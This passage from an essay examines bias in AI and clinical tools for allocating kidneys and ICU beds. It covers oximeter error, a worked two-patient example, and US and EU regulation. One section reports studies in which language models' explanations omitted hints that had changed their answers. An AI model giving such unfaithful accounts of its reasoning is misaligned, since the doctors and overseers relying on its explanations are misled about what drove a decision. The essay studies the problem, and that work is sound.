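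The evidence on organs is weaker. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among 15 real candidates for each of 20 donated kidneys. When the data left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose women and minority candidates more often than expected from their share of the candidates. But the candidates also differed in waiting time and distance from the donor, so this does not show that sex or race caused the choices.

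Two other kidney studies got different results on whether models leave close decisions to chance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that models rarely tossed a coin, even when the prompt offered that option. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found that models usually preferred a random choice when one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet might have contributed to the illness, whereas most people in an earlier study gave the kidney to the other patient. Models and people both gave patients' responsibility for their behaviour an average score of 4.4 out of 5, but most models rated it unfair to allocate kidneys on that basis. The newer study used different models and a different kind of case, so it doesn't show that models in general have become more likely to choose at random.

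### When the explanation leaves out the cue

Language models can explain their answers, but an explanation reveals a hidden proxy only if it mentions whatever changed the answer. A doctor could then reject any decision that relied on insurance or race.

The triage experiments provide little evidence on this. Zhang asked for a short clinical justification based on the official triage criteria, which left no obvious place to mention insurance. Aljohani and colleagues asked only for a rating. In the pain study, Young and Matthews collected a one-sentence reason with every answer but did not analyse the reasons.

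Experiments outside medicine give reason to doubt that a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers, for example by making "A" the correct option in every sample question. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A doctor who relied on either model's explanations would have missed the hint in most of these cases, though newer models may do better and a patient's race is not the same as a planted hint.

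Some explanations do name the trait. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) quotes one from Grok 3, which had to choose between two people for mental health care without knowing how ill either was. It chose a transgender man, and its stated reason was that he might face additional stress and discrimination because of his gender identity. A hospital could at least debate that reason. In the kidney study by Murray and colleagues, the models' explanations often included waiting time and distance from the donor. Those reasons may have been true, but they do not prove that sex and ethnicity had no influence.

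Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably remove bias. In *EQUITRIAGE*, step-by-step reasoning made four of the five models more likely to change their rating when the patient's sex changed. It also made all five agree less with nurses' ratings.

A hospital can check a model's explanations by running each case twice, changing only the suspect detail. Suppose that adding "uninsured" changes the rating in 50 of 500 cases, and the explanation mentions insurance in only 10 of those 50. A doctor reading the explanations would not learn that insurance had affected the other 40 ratings.

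## Writing criteria for the differences an AI system may act on

Because a model's explanations may leave out what influenced it, a hospital should decide in advance which facts about a patient may affect a ranking, and check each one. A general promise of fairness is too easy to make. SOFA's designers could have promised in good faith that their score did not discriminate, even though nobody had checked whether a score of 5 meant the same risk of death in every group.

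### Six requirements for each input

The table lists what a developer or hospital should write down for every input, with a case that shows why.

| Requirement | What to write down | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | How the input serves the purpose of the allocation | The UK liver score, whose five-year limit hid most of what young patients would gain |
| Quantity | What the input should measure | Software that used spending to represent illness |
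| Equal measurement | Evidence that equally ill people get the same value, whatever their group | Oximeters that read higher on dark skin |
| Acceptable path | Which routes from a protected trait to the score the hospital accepts, and why | Boston patients who may have scored worse because they arrived sicker |
| Performance at the cut-off | How often the input causes wrong decisions where decisions change | Oximeters that met the usual accuracy limit and still missed low oxygen |
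| Failure plan | What changes if a test fails, how soon, and who gets a remedy | Kidney patients who could not prove they had lost waiting time |

The aim and the quantity need separate entries because an input can pass one and fail the other. Illness was relevant to the care programmes' aim, but spending was a poor measure of it. To meet the criterion of equal measurement, the developer should have to show that any difference between groups is smaller than a limit set in advance. Otherwise an input could pass because the study was too small to detect a difference.

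Deciding which path is acceptable is a moral choice, and two hospitals could reasonably decide differently. Writing the choice down at least lets patients see what they may disagree with.

The failure plan should list the records to keep. Many eligible Black kidney patients got no waiting time back because their old laboratory results were missing. A hospital that uses a model should store each patient's inputs, the model's version and the resulting rank, so it can later find the people an error affected.

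Coston argues that if developers can't show that a model predicts the intended outcome better than a forbidden one, they should reconsider how they framed the problem, including whether it suits prediction at all. In one of Coston's examples, a British welfare department wanted to detect fraud but used inaccurate claims as its target. Those claims included honest mistakes, so adjusting the algorithm's weights would not have enabled it to distinguish mistakes from fraud. Investigators later found that the algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups defined by age, disability and other traits.

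### Two patients and one bed

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it, Ruth and Daniel. The hospital wants to save the most lives, so the bed should go to the patient whose chance of survival would rise more. An invented model estimates that rise in percentage points:

gain = 30 + 2 × (94 − SpO2) − 2 × (creatinine − 1) − (last year's spending / $10,000) − 3 [if the postcode has a high death rate]

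Both patients have an SpO2 of 91%. Ruth has dark skin, a creatinine of 3.0, past spending of $10,000 and a postcode with a high death rate. Daniel has light skin, a creatinine of 1.5, past spending of $30,000 and a postcode that doesn't have a high death rate. The model estimates a gain of 28 points for Ruth and 32 for Daniel, so Daniel gets the bed.

SpO2, the oximeter reading, serves the aim because the patients in this hospital who are shortest of oxygen gain most from intensive care. It is meant to measure the oxygen saturation of arterial blood (SaO2), but the hospital can't show that it does so equally well in all patients. Studies disagree about how large the error is in hospital oximeters, but the burden of proof is on whoever wants to use the reading. Skin colour affects the score by changing how light passes through the finger, and that is no reason to refuse anyone a bed.

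When two patients need the same bed, the decision depends on whose score is higher rather than on a fixed cut-off, so the hospital should test the model on pairs of past patients whose scores were close. An SpO2 reading that is 1 point too high lowers a patient's estimated gain by 2 points, which is enough to reverse any decision with a margin of less than 2 points.

The hospital decides to use SaO2 from an arterial sample instead for anyone who might get the bed. The developer also has to refit the model, because its weights came from the old readings. If staff can't take a sample in time, the hospital treats scores within 2 points of each other as tied.

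Creatinine is also relevant to the aim, since failing kidneys lower the chance of survival. But a single reading doesn't distinguish new kidney damage from old, and Black patients have higher readings on average than other patients with the same kidney function. The hospital could compare each patient's creatinine with that patient's usual level. If someone's body produces 13% more creatinine for reasons unrelated to the kidneys, both readings are 13% higher and their ratio stays the same. Ruth's level has been 3.0 for a year, so her ratio is 1. Daniel's has doubled from its usual 0.75 to 1.5, and he loses 3 points for this in the revised model.

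The hospital accepts an effect of race on the score if it comes through kidney damage, because damage lowers survival whatever caused it, but not if it comes through the unexplained difference in creatinine. The hospital also needs a plan for patients with no earlier creatinine test. If the model assumed that their usual level was normal, someone with undiagnosed kidney disease would seem to have a sudden injury and would lose priority because they had rarely seen a doctor. Cystatin C could help with these patients. Before adopting the ratio, the hospital should use data from past patients to check that the ratio predicts death equally well in each group.

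Past spending fails the second requirement. The developer meant it to represent other illnesses, but it records how much care a patient received. In the care-management software, Black patients lost places because of low spending. Here low spending would help them, because the model treats it as a sign of health. The $1,801 gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found between equally ill patients would be worth about 0.2 points. The hospital should remove the input anyway, since an error in a disadvantaged group's favour still sends beds to the wrong people. The revised model subtracts 1 point for each serious chronic condition, and Ruth and Daniel each have three. The change lowers Ruth's score by 2 points. A count of conditions can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so the hospital accepts the count only with a check against blood tests.

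Postcode doesn't measure anything about a patient's body. It may predict death because people from some areas arrive late, but the hospital can record that directly as the number of hours since symptoms began. Suppose postcode still improves the predictions, and using it would change 10 of 500 past decisions. If the patients it favours would gain on average 3 percentage points more in their chance of survival than those they displace, leaving it out loses about 0.3 lives per 500 decisions. The hospital accepts this loss to avoid refusing people a bed because of their address. A loss of 30 lives would be very hard to defend. The hospital keeps postcodes in a separate file because auditors still need them to check whether other inputs carry the same information.

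| | Ruth, before | Daniel, before | Revised input | Ruth, after | Daniel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 30 | 30 | Same | 30 | 30 |
| SpO2 | +6 | +6 | SaO2 (90% and 91%) | +8 | +6 |
| Creatinine | −4 | −1 | Rise from usual level | 0 | −3 |
| Past spending | −1 | −3 | Chronic conditions | −3 | −3 |
| Postcode | −3 | 0 | Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated gain | 28 | 32 | | 35 | 30 |

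Ruth now gets the bed. Critics would probably object to postcode first, but if the hospital had deleted only that input, Daniel would still have led by 1 point. Only the creatinine change would have reversed the decision by itself. The example shows every fault in one pair of patients, but many real pairs would stay in the same order after these changes.

Checking a model's inputs one at a time also misses anything the model leaves out. Because SOFA omits age, it made young patients look sicker than they were. The hospital should therefore list the strongest known predictors that its model does not use, and explain each omission.

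### Forbidden traits, permitted reasons or a general rule

The hospital also has to turn these decisions into instructions, especially if the AI system is a language model that reads a patient's whole record. It could forbid the system from using certain traits, list the only reasons it may use, or tell it to ignore irrelevant differences. The table shows how each approach would have handled three of the earlier faults.

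| Instruction | Kidney race coefficient | Oximeter error | SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use race, sex, age or disability | Removes it, along with age and sex | Misses it | Misses the error and prevents anyone from adding age |
| Use only these listed reasons | May allow it | Misses it without proof of equal measurement | Misses the error without a check of deaths at equal scores |
| Ignore irrelevant differences | Depends on what the system believes about race | Might catch it | Might catch part of it |

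A list of forbidden traits is easy to understand and check. It would have kept the race coefficient out of the kidney equations in 1999, but it would also have removed sex. Without an adjustment for sex, women's lower creatinine would make their kidneys look healthier than men's, and women would wait longer to qualify for a transplant.

A list of permitted reasons requires anyone who wants to use a fact to justify it. Postcode and past spending would be excluded unless someone made a case for them. But the designers of the race coefficient could have made a case, since filtration rate was a legitimate thing to estimate and race improved the estimate on average. Banning group averages would go too far, because every prediction applies a pattern from past patients to a new one. A better condition is that nobody may use a trait as a stand-in when a practical test can measure the relevant quantity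 in the individual. The coefficient would have failed this condition once cystatin C testing became widely available.

A list of permitted reasons alone would not have caught the oximeter error either, because low oxygen is a good reason to treat someone and the error was in the measurement. The list therefore has to refer to measurements that have passed the specification.

Telling a system to ignore irrelevant differences is the most flexible approach. A capable language model might suggest an arterial sample for a patient with dark skin and a borderline SpO2, even if nobody had written a rule about oximeters. But this flexibility also makes the system's behaviour hard to predict. For two decades the medical literature treated race as relevant to kidney function, and a model trained on it might have done the same.

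Experiments also suggest that models do not reliably follow such instructions. In the triage tests by Aljohani and colleagues, social details changed some ratings even though the prompt told the models to ignore them. Withholding such details can work better, so a hospital should keep unapproved facts from the system where it can. Doing so does not correct a faulty measurement, however.

The three approaches work best in combination. The permitted reasons should determine the ranking. The forbidden traits should trigger a review, with written exceptions such as sex in a kidney equation. The general rule should let the system raise a concern without acting on it. An instruction for the last bed might read:

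> Rank patients only by how much the bed would raise their chance of survival, using the approved inputs. If another fact seems important, or a measurement seems unreliable for a patient, tell the doctor in charge and do not change the ranking.

### Who should decide what is relevant

No single group is well placed to fill in the whole specification. Clinicians should define the quantity because they know what a test measures and where it goes wrong, though they can also share a mistaken belief for decades, as many did about race and muscle. Developers have the data and should have to produce the evidence on measurement and performance. But they should not choose the aim, because a customer's interest in saving money can easily become the target, as it did in care management.

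Patients and their advocates often notice problems early, as they did with the UK liver score's five-year limit and the first Massachusetts ventilator plan. But the patients who take part in consultations tend to belong to organised groups and may want priority for their own illness, while people who don't yet know they will need a bed have no one to represent them.

The aim and the acceptable paths affect everyone, so there is a good case for letting legislators, or public bodies that answer to them, choose both. Legislators are slow and a law can't describe every model, but they could set the aims a hospital may choose from, name the traits that need special justification, and require each hospital to publish its specification. An independent auditor should run the tests, because both the developer and the hospital have reasons to want the model to pass.

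Legislators also have to choose how definite to make their own lists. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare closed lists of protected traits with open lists, which courts can extend. Developers know what to check with a closed list, but an algorithm can treat people unfairly on grounds that are on no such list. They describe Dutch car insurers that charged customers more if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. A ban on discrimination by race or sex doesn't obviously cover these customers, but a list of permitted reasons would, because the insurer would have to explain what the letter has to do with driving.

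### Proxies that nobody foresaw

Any criteria written in advance will miss some proxies. This is a serious problem for a list of forbidden inputs, because the next model can use an input that isn't on the list. It is a smaller problem for a list of permitted inputs, which excludes any new input until someone has examined it.

The objection remains serious for text and images. A doctor's note or an X-ray counts as one input, but a model can extract thousands of features from it, and nobody can fill in six entries for each. A model can also detect a patient's race in X-rays from features that radiologists cannot see. A hospital could have a person or a separate program extract a few findings from the note, such as "new kidney injury", check those, and give the model nothing else. This loses information that sometimes matters. If the list omits seizures, a patient having one will be ranked as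 if they were not, unless staff can override the model.

If a hospital needs the model to use the full text or image, it has to rely on testing the model's output. It can compare deaths among patients with the same score, rerun cases with one detail changed, and repeat both tests after every update. These tests may find harm from a proxy that nobody has identified, but only after enough patients have passed through the system, which can take years for a small group. Unforeseen proxies are therefore a reason to introduce such a model first in decisions that staff can reverse, such as the order of appointments, and only later in decisions about who gets the last bed.

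### The US rule on decision tools

US hospitals already have a legal duty to look for some of these faults. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to decision tools in a rule, 45 CFR 92.210. According to the National Law Review, HHS learned of the problem through possible bias in states' crisis standards of care during the pandemic.

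eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online version of the regulations, sets out three duties. A hospital must not discriminate through its use of "patient care decision support tools". It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs "measure" one of the six traits. It must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. Hospitals had to comply with the second and third duties by May 1, 2025. The definition of these tools includes "non-automated" ones, so it covers a paper SOFA chart as well as an AI model.

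The word "measure" leaves a large gap in the duty to identify tools, and the text of 92.210 does not mention proxies. The duty clearly covers the old kidney equation, which used race, and it covers the 2021 equation and MELD 3.0 because they use sex. But an oximeter measures oxygen, and SOFA has no input for any of the six traits. On a plain reading, none of the four original inputs in Ruth and Daniel's case measures a protected trait either. The general ban would still apply to that model, but the hospital would have no specific duty to examine it.

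The rule was still in force in late 2026. On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations insofar as they covered gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and states that the others remain in force.

If HHS finds that a hospital has discriminated, it can order a remedy even for people who would have got into a programme without the discrimination. This power can help patients on a waiting list, because the hospital can restore the waiting time they lost, but it can do little for a patient who died without a bed.

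Hospitals also depend on developers for information about their tools. A federal programme certifies health software, but a rule released on October 26, 2026 cuts 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. A hospital that wants evidence for each input would be wise to require it in the purchase contract rather than rely on certification.

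### Unintended racial effects after July 2026

A practice has a *disparate impact* if it disadvantages a group without naming the group or intending to harm it. The oximeter and SOFA faults are examples. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act banned unjustified racial effects of this kind in federally funded programmes. The government has now withdrawn much of that ban. In 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) amended its Title VI regulations that December, and HHS announced a similar rule on July 23, 2026, effective immediately.

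LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* lists the deleted provisions. They include the ban on criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin, and a provision that let programmes give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. Individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001. Enforcement therefore depended on the government, and with the provisions gone, these claims have almost no route under Title VI.

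HHS argues that the old provisions encouraged hospitals to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. Paula Stannard, who directs its civil rights office, said the department would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". This is a reasonable objection to judging a score by each group's share of the beds, since one group may really be sicker. It is much weaker against comparing deaths among patients with the same score, which can show that the score is an inaccurate measure of how ill people are. Such an error can be corrected without sorting anyone by race, for example by replacing SpO2 with SaO2 for every patient.

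HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. But US courts generally require proof that someone acted because the action would disadvantage a group, not merely despite knowing that it would. A court might not find intentional discrimination if a hospital knew its oximeters gave inaccurate readings on dark skin but kept them because new ones were expensive.

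It is unclear how far the change affects section 1557. The regulations in eCFR take their specific prohibitions on race discrimination from the Title VI rules, which no longer prohibit discriminatory effects. Under the same regulations, however, those specific prohibitions do not limit the general ban on discrimination. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act* counts section 1557 among the later laws that follow a disparate-impact model. Courts may have to decide whether a tool with unintended racial effects violates section 1557.

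LeadingAge notes that the July change is limited to Title VI, which does not cover age, sex or disability. A triage score that unintentionally disadvantages disabled patients may therefore be easier to challenge than one that does the same to Black patients.

### Emergency triage and sensitive data in the EU

Annex III of the EU's 2024 AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This duty covers proxies better than the US duty to identify tools does, because it applies whether or not an input measures a protected trait.

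These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on July 24, postponed them. The National Law Review gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems that are high-risk because of Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, gives a 12-month delay, to August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, a group that includes medical devices. The model that ranked Ruth and Daniel sorts emergency patients and might also count as a medical device, so its developer would need legal advice on which date applies. A score for planned transplants is not emergency triage, but it could be high-risk for other reasons.

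Testing for bias requires data that European law protects. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health. A developer therefore needs a legal basis for using ethnicity data to compare a model's errors across ethnic groups. Age and sex are not special categories, so ordinary data-protection rules apply to them.

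The July amendment added Article 4a. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, it allows developers of high-risk systems to exceptionally process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must safeguard people's rights and meet several conditions, the first being that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The 2024 act already had a similar exception, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the amendment as extending the legal basis for some of this work.

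An oximeter test should meet the first condition easily, because data on invented patients can't show how a real device reads on dark skin. But many European hospitals do not record ethnicity, so permission to use that data may be of little help. For this fault, a measurement of skin colour would be more useful than ethnicity anyway. A developer should probably treat that measurement as sensitive data too, since it can reveal ethnic origin.
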